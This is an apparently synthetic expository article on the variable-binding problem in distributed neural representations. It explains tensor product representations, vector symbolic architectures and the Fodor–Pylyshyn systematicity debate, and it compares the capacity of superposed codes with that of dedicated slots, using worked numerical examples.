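# The variable-binding problem in distributed representations: superposed codes and dedicated slots

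## Why a sum of concept vectors cannot say who did what

The variable-binding problem is the question of how a neural network, in a brain or a computer, keeps track of which item fills which position in a structure. A network that reads "cats chase dogs" has to represent both the words and who does the chasing, because "dogs chase cats" uses the same words for a different event. The same problem arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and in computer code, where a program sets x to one value and y to another. The name comes from logic and programming, where binding a variable means giving it a value.

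An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each holding a number, and the numbers across a group of units form a vector. Most networks use distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items, so no single unit stands for cats, for example. Similar items can then have similar patterns, which helps a network apply what it has learned about one to the other. The drawback is that two items represented at the same time occupy the same units.

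Researchers on binding describe a structure as a set of roles, which are positions, and fillers, which are the content placed in them. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) divide "cats chase dogs" into the fillers cats, chase and dogs and the roles subject, verb and object. Binding means recording which filler has which role, and unbinding means recovering the filler from the role.

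### What addition loses

The obvious way to put several concepts into one vector is to add up their vectors. Suppose cats = [1, 0, 2], chase = [0, 3, 1] and dogs = [2, 1, 0]. Then:

- cats + chase + dogs = [3, 4, 3]
- dogs + chase + cats = [3, 4, 3]

Addition ignores order, so the two sentences get the same vector, no matter how long the vectors are. Later layers can't recover the difference, because they receive the same input for both sentences and so must produce the same output.

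This limit matters because much of the research on the insides of AI systems roughly assumes that networks work by addition. The linear representation hypothesis, as McCoy and colleagues frame it, holds that each concept has its own vector and that a network's internal vector is the sum of the vectors for whatever concepts are present. In their example, dogs is [2.0, −0.3], jump is [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. The hypothesis ties together several methods that have taught researchers a lot, including arithmetic on word vectors and sparse autoencoders, which break an internal vector into a weighted sum of learned directions. (The weights don't capture word order if they express only how confidently the network registers a concept.) A sum is enough to represent "dogs jump", since there is only one way to put that noun and verb together, but it gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs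 chase cats" the same vector.

The same problem arises in vision. If four units stand for red, blue, square and circle, a red square is [1, 0, 1, 0] and a blue circle is [0, 1, 0, 1], which add up to [1, 1, 1, 1]. A blue square and a red circle also add up to [1, 1, 1, 1].

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify the lost information in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They distinguish a scene's feature code, which lists the features that occur anywhere in it, from its object code, which lists the combinations of features that occur. The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. They define binding information as the mutual information between the object code and the network's representation, which is the number of bits by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about which objects are present. If the two four-unit scenes are equally likely, a perfect feature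 code leaves exactly one bit unresolved. The shortfall grows quickly with the number of objects. If five objects all differ in colour and shape, their colours and shapes can be paired in 120 ways, all with the same feature code.

Working systems make such mistakes. Huang and colleagues reproduce a case in which a vision-language model had to describe one cell of a grid puzzle, but merged the contents of two neighbouring cells and gave the description "a triangle with an X inside".

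The observation is much older than these models. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) complained that the conventional theory of the brain could not express relations between active cells, such as belonging to the same object. He proposed that cells for features of one object would fire in step. His later review, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, traced the problem to an example that Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, published in 1961. Rosenblatt imagined four neurons that respond, respectively, to a triangle anywhere, a square anywhere, anything in the upper half of the visual field, and anything in the lower half. A fifth neuron is supposed to detect a square in the upper half by firing when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. It also fires, wrongly, when a triangle sits above a square. Von der Malsburg calls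 this fusing of all active features into one whole the "superposition catastrophe".

People are prone to a version of this problem. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that vision registers colours, shapes and other features separately and in parallel, and that focused attention then combines the features found at one location. They timed people searching for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, as if people checked them one by one at about 60 milliseconds each. When the target had a feature of its own (it was blue, or it was an S), each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds. The theory also predicts that people who can't attend properly will sometimes see "illusory conjunctions", real features in the wrong combination, and experimenters had already reported some. How the brain combines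 features correctly the rest of the time remains unresolved after decades of research, according to *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*.

### One feature for every pair

The quickest fix is to keep the sum but change the vectors in it. The network could have one direction for cats-as-subject and another, unrelated one for cats-as-object. Each is an atomic pair feature, a single learned direction for a whole filler-role pair that shares no parts with the direction for any other pair. The two sentences then have different sums, and the linear representation hypothesis still holds, though it needs more concepts. McCoy and colleagues consider this option but doubt that language models use it.

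A network with a separate feature for each pairing of F fillers with R roles needs F × R features. For 50,000 words and 10 roles, that is 500,000 features, compared with 50,010 if each word and each role had its own vector. This is perhaps within reach of a large model, but the features can't always show who did what when there is more than one clause. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 attack on neural networks as a theory of the mind, considered the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. Its features would be John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same six features.

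A network can tell these beliefs apart only if each feature specifies the whole event, as in "John as the agent of a loving of Mary". With N nouns and V verbs, that takes N × V × N features for the agents alone, one for each simple sentence the vocabulary can form. For 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, that is a hundred billion features. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this a "grotesque explosion of primitives" and add that it still doesn't work, because the features can't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the same sentence with the clauses swapped.

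Combinations multiply in vision too. Five properties with ten values each need 50 detectors if each detector handles one value, and 100,000 if each handles one complete combination. Von der Malsburg adds that a brain can't create a new cell on the spot for a combination it has just encountered.

O'Reilly and Busby pointed out in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* that this count assumes a separate unit for each combination, which a code may not need. They describe a code for three colours and three shapes, with six units for the single features and one extra unit that fires for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. When a scene contains two objects that differ in both colour and shape, the extra unit settles which colour goes with which shape. It wouldn't be enough for three such objects, because six different pairings would share the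 same feature code and a single on-off unit can separate only two groups. O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network with 200 hidden units to answer questions about the positions of two objects, a task with 62,400 possible inputs. After training on about a quarter of them, the network was roughly 95% correct on familiar objects in untrained locations. The explosion in the number of units is therefore an argument against codes with a separate unit for each pair, but not against codes in which each unit responds to many pairs.

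Numbers are probably the lesser worry. Fodor and Pylyshyn's more influential argument is about systematicity, the fact that some abilities come together. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". If John-agent and John-patient are atomic, they have no more in common with each other than either has with "has a handle". A network could then learn one and never acquire the other, and we couldn't explain why this doesn't happen to people. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must have parts, as sentences have words, and that a neural network could supply such parts only by implementing a conventional symbol-processing machine. Many network researchers disagree with the second conclusion.

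CLIP, a model trained to turn images and captions into vectors so that an image lands near its caption, seems to have something like this defect. It often matches images and captions as if each were a bag of concepts. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is close to a sum of one vector per object. But they found no simple rule for deriving an object's vector from its colour and shape, which suggests that CLIP has more or less memorised the combinations. They think this is why its image and text encoders fail to agree on combinations that were not in the training data. They also trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes. When the training data was varied enough, these models learned to combine concepts by multiplication and handled new combinations.

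### What a solution has to do

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, a long review of the subject, take Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand seriously and look for the answer inside neural networks. They blame the binding problem for the failure of networks to generalise as people do. Their criteria, von der Malsburg's and the systematicity argument together come to four requirements:

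- The network has to form a binding at once, when the sentence or scene arrives, because every scene brings its own groupings and there is no time to retrain.
- It has to hold several bindings together without mixing up their contents. The number can be modest: by common estimates human working memory holds only about three to nine objects.
- It has to reuse the same filler in any role, so that whatever it has learned about cats as subjects carries over to cats as objects.
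- It has to accept pairs it has never met. Someone who reads for the first time that penguins audited a bank knows who audited whom.

A plain sum reuses its fillers perfectly and binds nothing. Atomic pair features do bind, but they fail on reuse and on new pairs.

Researchers have worked most on two accounts of how a network might meet all four requirements. In one, the network multiplies each filler vector by a role vector and adds the products into one shared vector or matrix. Cats-times-subject is a different pattern from cats-times-object, so the two sentences get different sums, yet both patterns contain the same vector for cats. The result is called a superposed code because it adds several bindings together over the same units. The best-known version is the tensor product representation. The drawback of sharing units is interference, meaning that the other bindings in the vector cause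 error in recovering any one filler.

On the other account, the network keeps each role's filler, or each object's features, in a dedicated slot, which may be a group of units, a whole vector or a position in the text. Fillers in different slots don't interfere, but the network has to route each one to the right slot, and it may run out of slots. The slots also need a common format. If the pattern for cats in the subject slot is unrelated to the pattern for cats in the object slot, the network is again using atomic pair features, with a separate feature for each combination of concept and role. For some choices of role vector, the two accounts describe the same network.

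### Two meanings of "superposition", and some vocabulary

The word "superposition" has two meanings that are easily confused. In a superposed code, it means adding several bindings into one vector, and von der Malsburg's catastrophe occurs when a network adds the features without binding them. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, use "feature superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart, but activating one feature then changes the readout of the other two, even if only one is ever active at a time. Either kind of superposition can occur without the other. A vector with one dimension for every filler-role pair can hold many bindings as a sum without any feature superposition.

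Much of the recent evidence on binding comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's place in the sequence is its token position. The residual stream is the vector that the transformer keeps at each position and updates layer by layer. Attention moves information between positions by adding to one position's vector a weighted mix of information from others. It shares little with Treisman's attention except the name. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as which noun is the subject, from a network's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an internal vector with the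 one from another input and see whether the network's behaviour changes. For instance, they might put a vector from "dogs chase cats" into a run on "cats chase dogs".

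## Binding by multiplication: the tensor product representation

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, introduced the tensor product representation in a 1987 conference paper. He presented the full theory in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on neural networks.

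Many networks of the time represented fillers as patterns but gave every role its own group of units. Smolensky represented roles as patterns too, so "subject" is a vector, just as "cats" is.

### Building the code

A modeller first decides what the fillers and roles are, and gives each of them a vector. For every binding, the network then takes the outer product of the filler vector f and the role vector r, written f ⊗ r. This is a grid of numbers with one row for each element of f and one column for each element of r, and each cell holds the product of its row's element and its column's element. Finally, the network adds the grids together. A structure in which filler f₁ has role r₁, f₂ has r₂ and so on gets the matrix

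S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For a small example, take "cats chase dogs" and leave out the verb. Let cats = [1, 0], dogs = [0, 1], subject = [1, 0] and object = [0.6, 0.8]. Then:

- cats ⊗ subject = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]
- dogs ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]
- the sum is [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

For "dogs chase cats" the same steps give [[0.6, 0.8], [1, 0]], so the two sentences now have different codes. The order of addition still doesn't affect the sum, but the roles are preserved because each product encodes its word's role.

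Each cell stands for a conjunction of one unit in the filler pattern and one unit in the role pattern. If the filler unit responds to animals and the role unit responds to roles that involve acting on something, the cell that combines them responds to an animal acting on something. If every filler and every role has its own unit, each cell is just an atomic feature for one filler-role pair. The scheme improves on a set of such features only when the patterns overlap.

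How much better follows from a short identity. The similarity of two bindings, measured by the inner product (multiply matching elements and add up), is the product of the similarities of their parts:

(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ s) = (f · g)(r · s)

If lions resemble cats, lions-as-subject resembles cats-as-subject to the same degree. Roles work the same way. Here subject · object = 0.6, so cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have a similarity of 0.6. This overlap helps generalisation across roles but also causes interference.

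### Getting a filler back out

To unbind a role, the network multiplies the matrix by a vector. The obvious choice is the role vector itself, and Smolensky calls this self-addressing unbinding. In the example, multiplying by subject = [1, 0] returns [1, 0.6], which is cats plus 0.6 of dogs. The 0.6 is the overlap between the two roles. With more bindings, the result would also include every other filler, weighted by its role's overlap with the subject role.

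The network can remove the leak by multiplying the matrix by a different vector, u, whose inner product is 1 with subject and 0 with object. The vector [1, −0.75] works, since its inner product with object is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. The result is [1, 0], which is exactly cats. The corresponding vector for the object role is [0, 1.25], which returns dogs.

This works in general if the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The proof takes two lines:

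1. If the role vectors are linearly independent, then for each role j there is a vector u_j such that r_i · u_j is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.
2. So S u_j = Σ_i f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j.

When there are as many roles as role dimensions, the role vectors form the columns of a square matrix, and the unbinding vectors are the rows of its inverse (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016, *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*). Here the inverse is [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]].

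The proof puts no condition on the fillers, which can overlap to any degree, but it assumes that each role has only one filler. If two fillers share a role, unbinding returns their sum.

Exact recovery has two drawbacks, though. The unbinding vector for subject depends on all the other roles in use, so adding a role can change it, whereas the role vector is already available. The unbinding vector can also be long, which amplifies any noise in the matrix. Its length is 1.25 in the example, but would be 7 if subject and object had a similarity of 0.99. Orthogonal role vectors of length 1 avoid both problems because each is its own unbinding vector, but they lose the generalisation that comes from overlap.

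The same matrix also gives the role for a known filler. Multiplying it by the cats vector on the filler side returns [1, 0], the subject role. For "dogs chase dogs", multiplying by the dogs vector would return the sum of the subject and object vectors, since dogs fills both roles.

Smolensky showed how a network could do all this with connections that multiply two incoming activities. The patterns on the filler units and the role units together produce the grid on a set of binding units, which accumulate successive bindings. This is formally the same as Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units in proportion to the product of their activities. Each binding unit's activity corresponds to the strength of one connection.

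The number of bindings a network can hold therefore doesn't depend on how many it can form at once. Smolensky thinks this fits human vision, which holds a huge number of bindings between properties and locations but seems to form them for only a small region at a time, in steps of about 50 milliseconds.

### Size and saturation

The code needs one unit for each pair of a filler dimension and a role dimension. With 500-dimensional word vectors and 10 role dimensions, that is 5,000 units regardless of vocabulary size, whereas the number of atomic pair features grows with the vocabulary. The product still requires many units, and Smolensky listed the "potentially prohibitive growth" in their number among the limits of his analysis. Some earlier models in effect computed this grid of products and discarded most of its cells, and later schemes compress the product into a vector of fixed size.

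Exact unbinding also fails when there are more roles than role dimensions, because the role vectors can't be linearly independent. Suppose we add a third role, recipient = [0, 1], to represent "cats give dogs fish". Then object = 0.6 × subject + 0.8 × recipient, so fish as the object has the same matrix as fish at strength 0.6 as the subject plus fish at strength 0.8 as the recipient. An unbinding vector for subject would have to be at right angles to both object and recipient, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is.

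A network with a separate pool of units for each role fails abruptly when it runs out of pools. Smolensky gives the example of NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English and took in seven letters at a time through seven pools of units, so it could not represent an eighth. A tensor product code can always take another binding, though this increases the error in reading out the others. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation. Different structures may then share the same representation, but changing any one filler still changes the representation.

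He calculated how quickly errors build up when the role vectors are random, have length 1 in N dimensions, and are each used to unbind their own filler. The expected size of the leak from one role into another is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), which shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With 100 role dimensions, each leak has an expected size of 0.08, and the sizes of the leaks add up to the strength of the correct filler at about 13 bindings.

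Smolensky notes that this estimate is very conservative, because leaks can be positive or negative and partly cancel. With this cancellation, the typical error reaches the strength of the correct filler only at about 100 bindings. Without noise, exact unbinding would recover all 100 fillers perfectly, because 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent.

### Structures inside structures

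So far each role occurs once. Fodor and Pylyshyn's pair of beliefs, that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, needs two agents and two patients. If the network uses the same three roles for both clauses, it stores

(John + Bill) ⊗ agent + (loves + hates) ⊗ verb + (Mary + Sally) ⊗ patient

and the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary gives the same total. Multiplication has bound words to roles, but nothing binds the roles of one clause together.

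Taking the outer product of three or more vectors solves this problem. The result is a tensor, an array with one index for each vector. The number of indices is the tensor's order, so a vector has order 1 and a matrix has order 2. The first belief can be represented as loves ⊗ John ⊗ Mary + hates ⊗ Bill ⊗ Sally, which has order 3 and differs from the tensor for the second belief. To find whom John loves, the network multiplies the tensor by loves and by John. If all the word vectors are at right angles to one another and have length 1, the first term gives Mary and the second gives zero.

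Whole structures can also be fillers. For "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally", the network could multiply the first clause's tensor by a vector for "effect" and the second's by a vector for "cause", then add the results. Swapping the clauses gives a different total, so the method handles the case that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no set of features could.

Every level of nesting multiplies the size of the array. If each symbol has a vector of d numbers, a tensor of order 4 has d⁴ cells, or 100 million when d is 100. Exact recovery of trees of unlimited depth requires infinitely many role dimensions, so a real network must either have a depth limit or be subject to saturation.

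A network using tensor products can operate on a structure without taking it apart. Smolensky proved that one fixed linear map removes the first item of a list and moves every other item up a place. The same map works for any items because it changes only the roles, not the fillers. Other linear maps extract the left or right branch of a tree.

Smolensky and colleagues extended this to simple inference. In one example, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple, and the question is where the apple was before the kitchen. They encode each fact as an order-4 tensor that combines "is at", the thing, its location and the time. One tensor operation carries facts forward from one moment to the next. Another combines "the apple is at John" with "John is at the office" to add "the apple is at the office". When John drops the apple, the network adds a negative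 copy of "the apple is at John", which cancels the original. They designed these operations by hand and assumed that a separate program had already translated the English into logic, so the example shows what such a code can support, but not whether a network would learn it.

### Whether the parts can cause anything

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They held to the earlier dilemma that neural networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a classical symbol system.

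Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to tensor products rests on their definition of a "Classical constituent": one expression is a constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. For example, anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" has to write "cats". According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, which quotes the definition, they concluded that the constituents of a tensor product are not actually there, so they can't cause anything and no process can be sensitive to them.

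The worked example makes this hard to see because its vectors are so simple that the role vectors appear as rows of the matrix. With cats = [0.8, 0.6], dogs = [−0.6, 0.8] and the same roles as before, "cats chase dogs" becomes [[0.44, −0.48], [1.08, 0.64]]. The binding units hold only these four numbers, none of which occurs in the vectors for cats, dogs or the roles. Multiplying the matrix by [1, −0.75] still recovers the vector for cats, [0.8, 0.6].

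Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, sets out and tries to answer two more of Fodor and McLaughlin's objections. The first is that a vector has no unique decomposition. The original matrix, [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], is also [1, 0.6] ⊗ [1, 0] + [0, 0.8] ⊗ [0, 1], with different fillers and a different second role. The second is that someone could wire a network to represent "a loves b" only if it also represents "b loves a", but could just as well wire it to represent "a loves b" only if it also represents *The Last of the Mohicans*. Neural networks as such would then not explain why human abilities come in systematic groups.

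Smolensky's reply distinguishes two levels of description. He wrote in a later paper that mental representations are patterns of activity when analysed at the lower level, and that the same representations are symbolic structures when analysed at a higher level. In Guarini's account of the position, only a description of the individual units is complete and exact. In a classical system, by contrast, a description of the symbols predicts everything the system will do as long as the hardware works. The tensor product network therefore has parts at the higher level without implementing a classical machine.

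The reply concedes, as Smolensky wrote in his 1987 paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, that the analyst builds a complex representation out of simpler ones, "not necessarily" the network. Fodor and McLaughlin could fairly ask why anyone should credit the network with parts that appear only in the analyst's description.

Guarini points out that decomposition raises the same question for classical systems, since something has to make them split "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In both cases, the system's design determines the split. He also argues that Fodor and McLaughlin should have directed their systematicity objection at this architecture rather than at neural networks in general. A network that multiplies any filler by any role and adds the results can represent "Jill loves Jack" if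 it can represent "Jack loves Jill". That seems right, but the problem remains for trained networks, since nothing guarantees that they will learn to multiply. CLIP apparently doesn't, at least not by any simple rule.

The causal objection looks weaker. When a later unit multiplies the matrix by an exact unbinding vector, the subject's filler is the only part of the sentence that affects its output. The output changes if the subject changes from cats to lions, but not if the object changes from dogs to fish. If that kind of dependence is enough for causation, the filler is a cause even though no unit displays it. If causes have to be separate physical items, the filler isn't a cause, but then it is unclear why systematicity should require such causes.

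Aydede thinks both sides attach too much importance to how the parts are stored. He holds that a network whose processes respond to syntactic structure has a language of thought, with or without explicit constituents, and that whether a network can do this without them is largely an empirical question. The original parties didn't settle it. Smolensky replied at length, McLaughlin (1997) gave a partial answer in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, and Fodor (1997) maintained in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

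Researchers can test the causal claim by changing only one supposed constituent. To turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase dogs", they would subtract cats ⊗ subject from the network's internal vector, add dogs ⊗ subject and let the network continue processing. If the network then behaves as it does when given "dogs chase dogs", the component affects behaviour as a constituent should. Researchers have since made such edits in trained networks.

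The same method can tell rival decompositions apart. In the worked example, the correct edit produces [[0, 0], [1.6, 0.8]], and exact unbinding recovers dogs in the subject role at full strength. Under the rival decomposition, the edit replaces [1, 0.6] with dogs and produces [[0, 0], [1, 0.8]]. Exact unbinding then recovers dogs in the subject role at a strength of only 0.4, because the edit also removed part of the object's binding. A network that relies on the first decomposition should respond normally to the first edit and less reliably to the second. Any remaining mismatch with its behaviour on the real sentence would be relevant to Smolensky's other claim, that a description in terms of fillers and roles is only approximately true of the network.

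## Bindings in a vector of fixed size, and how many fit

The tensor product can recover every filler exactly, but it takes up a lot of units, especially for nested structures. A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) compresses the product into a vector no longer than the filler's. Gayler introduced the name for a family of such schemes in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. They differ in how they turn the n² cells of the outer product into n numbers, but all bind by something like multiplication and combine bindings by addition. A word and a paragraph both take up n numbers. The compression introduces noise, which grows with every binding until the network starts to read back the wrong fillers.

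### Three ways to shrink a product

The simplest scheme is Gayler's own, multiply-add-permute. Each filler and role is a random list of +1s and −1s. Binding multiplies the two lists element by element, which keeps only the diagonal of the outer-product grid. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, every vector is its own inverse, so multiplying by the role a second time undoes the binding.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, use every cell. Plate binds by circular convolution, which adds up the cells along each diagonal of the grid, wrapping round at the edge. For vectors a and b with three elements each, numbered from 0:

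- c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁
- c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂
- c₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀

The elements are random real numbers, and the usual unbinding operation only roughly reverses the binding. Hiratani and Sompolinsky calculated that even when a long vector holds a single pair, the mean squared error is half the filler's variance (*Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, 2022). A Fourier transform turns circular convolution into element-by-element multiplication of complex numbers, so one variant of Plate's scheme uses complex numbers from the start and skips the transforms (*Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture*, 2026).

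Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, from the 1990s, use 0s and 1s and bind with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0 where two elements match and 1 where they differ. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, XOR becomes Gayler's multiplication. The adding step differs from Gayler's because it takes a majority vote at each element to keep the result binary.

### Bind, add, unbind, clean up

Here are the vectors for "cats chase dogs" in Gayler's scheme, without the verb and with only eight elements each:

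- cats = [1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1]
- dogs = [1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1]
- subject = [1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1]
- object = [1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1]

Binding gives cats × subject = [1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1] and dogs × object = [1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1]. Their sum, [2, 0, 0, −2, 0, −2, 0, −2], represents "Cats chase dogs". "Dogs chase cats" gives [2, 0, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2], so the two sentences have different codes. Each code uses eight numbers, whereas a tensor product of the same vectors would use 64.

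To find the subject, the network multiplies the sum by the subject vector and gets [2, 0, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 2]. This is cats plus a leftover, dogs × object × subject, that stands for nothing. In the last step, called clean-up, the network compares this noisy result with a list of known fillers and picks the best match. The inner product is 8 with cats and 0 with dogs. If the list also contains fish = [1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1], fish scores 4 by chance. Cats has the highest score, so the network replaces the noisy vector with the clean vector for cats.

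A list of 1,000 fillers with 1,000 elements each holds a million numbers, so the scheme saves space only if the network has to store its vocabulary anyway. Clean-up also can't return anything that isn't on the list, but it makes exact unbinding less valuable. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) note that systems built on tensor products usually finish with a vocabulary search too, and question whether exactness is worth the extra resources when the search makes it redundant.

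### Jackendoff's challenges

In 2002 the linguist Ray Jackendoff set four challenges for theories of how the brain handles language. Gayler's replies show what these operations can do beyond storing a simple sentence.

Jackendoff's first challenge is the amount of binding in language. His example is the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". Gayler counted roughly 130 tokens and 160 relations between them in Jackendoff's analysis of its sound, grammar and meaning. The brain has to assemble all of these in the time it takes to hear the sentence. Multiplication is fast enough in principle, because it takes one pass through a layer of units and works the same way on new combinations as on old ones.

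The "problem of 2" is how to represent two stars at once. Adding star to star just gives 2 × star, a stronger version of one star. Binding each star to its size works for a little star and a big star. It fails for a little star and a red star, because

little × star + red × star = (little + red) × star

and that could equally be one little red star. Gayler's solution is to give each object a frame, with its own vector:

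frame1 × (is-a × star + size × little) + frame2 × (is-a × star + colour × red)

The same method handles Fodor and Pylyshyn's pair of beliefs about John, Mary, Bill and Sally, with one frame for each clause. Each term is now a product of three vectors but still has only n elements. Gayler makes each frame vector by permuting the frame's contents, which means shuffling their elements in a fixed way. Two frames with identical contents therefore get identical vectors, which Gayler thinks is reasonable.

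Permutation also protects nested structures. In a scheme where every vector is its own inverse, subject × (subject × cats) equals cats, so a role nested inside the same role cancels out. Permuting the elements of subject × cats before binding it again prevents this.

Jackendoff's third challenge is variables, the placeholders in rules of grammar. Gayler handles them by substitution. Multiplying a structure by x × b replaces x with b wherever x occurs, so x × y + x × z becomes b × y + b × z in one step. This works cleanly because every term in his example contains x. If we multiply "cats chase dogs" by cats × lions, the subject correctly becomes lions, but dogs × object becomes dogs × object × cats × lions, and a query for the object no longer returns dogs. A network would have to restrict the substitution to the intended part of the structure.

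The fourth challenge is that working memory and long-term memory seem to hold the same structures, though neural networks usually store working memory in the activity of units and long-term memory in connection strengths. Gayler argues that this physical difference matters less than the difference in mathematical form, because the usual models represent working memory as vectors and long-term memory as matrices.

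Gayler's replies concern what the operations make possible. He admits that nobody had yet built a system that composes whatever structure the input requires, and he says little about how many terms a vector can hold.

### How many bindings fit

For random vectors of +1s and −1s, the answer takes a few lines. Suppose a vector of N elements holds M bindings, and the clean-up list has D fillers. Unbinding role r_j gives

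f_j + (the other M − 1 fillers, each multiplied by its own role and by r_j)

Clean-up then scores every filler on the list by its inner product with this result.

1. The right filler matches itself at all N elements, which contributes N. The other bindings contribute (M − 1)N random signs, which average zero and have a variance of (M − 1)N.
2. A wrong filler gets only random signs, MN of them, so its score averages zero and has a variance of MN.
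3. The gap between the averages is N, and the typical noise is √(MN). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore s = N/√(MN) = √(N/M).

The lookup succeeds if the right filler outscores all D − 1 others. With many elements the scores follow a bell curve, and the probability of success is

p = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(D−1) dh

Here φ(h) is the probability density for the right filler's score to lie h standard deviations from its average, and Φ(h + s) is the chance that any one wrong filler then scores lower. The formula comes from Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, who derived it for sequences in which each symbol is bound to its position. For N = 1,000 and D = 1,000 it gives:

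| Bindings in the vector | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct lookups, superposed code | Items held by ten slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | all but about 1 in a billion | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 99.97% | 10 of 20 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 99% | 10 of 30 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 88% | 10 of 50 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 47% | 10 of 100 |

When errors are rare, the error rate ε is roughly ½(D − 1)e^(−s²/4), so a network needs about 4 ln(D/2ε) elements per binding. Doubling the number of bindings doubles the required vector length, but doubling the vocabulary increases it only slightly. By the ratio in the table, encoding Jackendoff's 160 relations with 1,000 possible fillers would take about 5,300 elements for 99% of lookups to succeed. That is a small number for a brain or a language model, although the estimate assumes random vectors and treats each relation as a single term.

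Frady and colleagues found that the same √(N/M) governs Gayler's scheme, Plate's, the complex-number variant and binding by random rotation matrices, and their simulations matched the theory. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) recounts that Plate had already shown that capacity grows in proportion to N. But his approximation underestimated capacity. With 27 symbols, it implied a maximum of 0.11 bits of recoverable information per neuron, while the full formula gives nearly 0.4.

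### The same numbers as ten slots

We could also divide the 1,000 numbers into ten slots of 100 and store one filler in each. The slots don't interfere, so the network recovers all ten fillers exactly. At ten bindings, the superposed code is practically as good. An eleventh binding has no slot, but adding it to the superposed code only raises the error rate to about eight in a billion.

At 100 bindings, the superposed code returns about 47 correct fillers and the slots return ten. The slots' ten are certain to be correct, but a user of the superposed code can't tell which of its fillers are correct, except that one chosen by a narrow margin in the clean-up is more likely to be wrong.

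The comparison is somewhat unfair to slots, because 100 numbers are far more than a slot needs to pick out one of 1,000 fillers. Ten binary units are enough, since they have 1,024 patterns. A thousand binary units could therefore make up 100 slots and hold all 100 items perfectly. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018), Frady, Kleyko and Sommer find that the raw capacity of this kind of code reaches the theoretical maximum of 1 bit per neuron, while the limit for superposed codes is a little over 0.5 bits.

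Tightly packed slots are fragile, though, because nearly all the patterns are in use and one flipped unit usually turns a filler into a different one. Frady and colleagues found that the packed code fails with even small amounts of noise. A superposed code can make up for noise with extra elements, and so can slots that are longer than they need to be, such as the slots of 100 numbers. But slots are more vulnerable to concentrated damage. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) notes that any subset of a superposed vector's elements represents the same thing as the whole vector, only less precisely. If 500 adjacent units fail, the ten-slot memory loses five items, while the superposed code with ten bindings keeps all ten and fewer than one lookup in 3,000 goes wrong.

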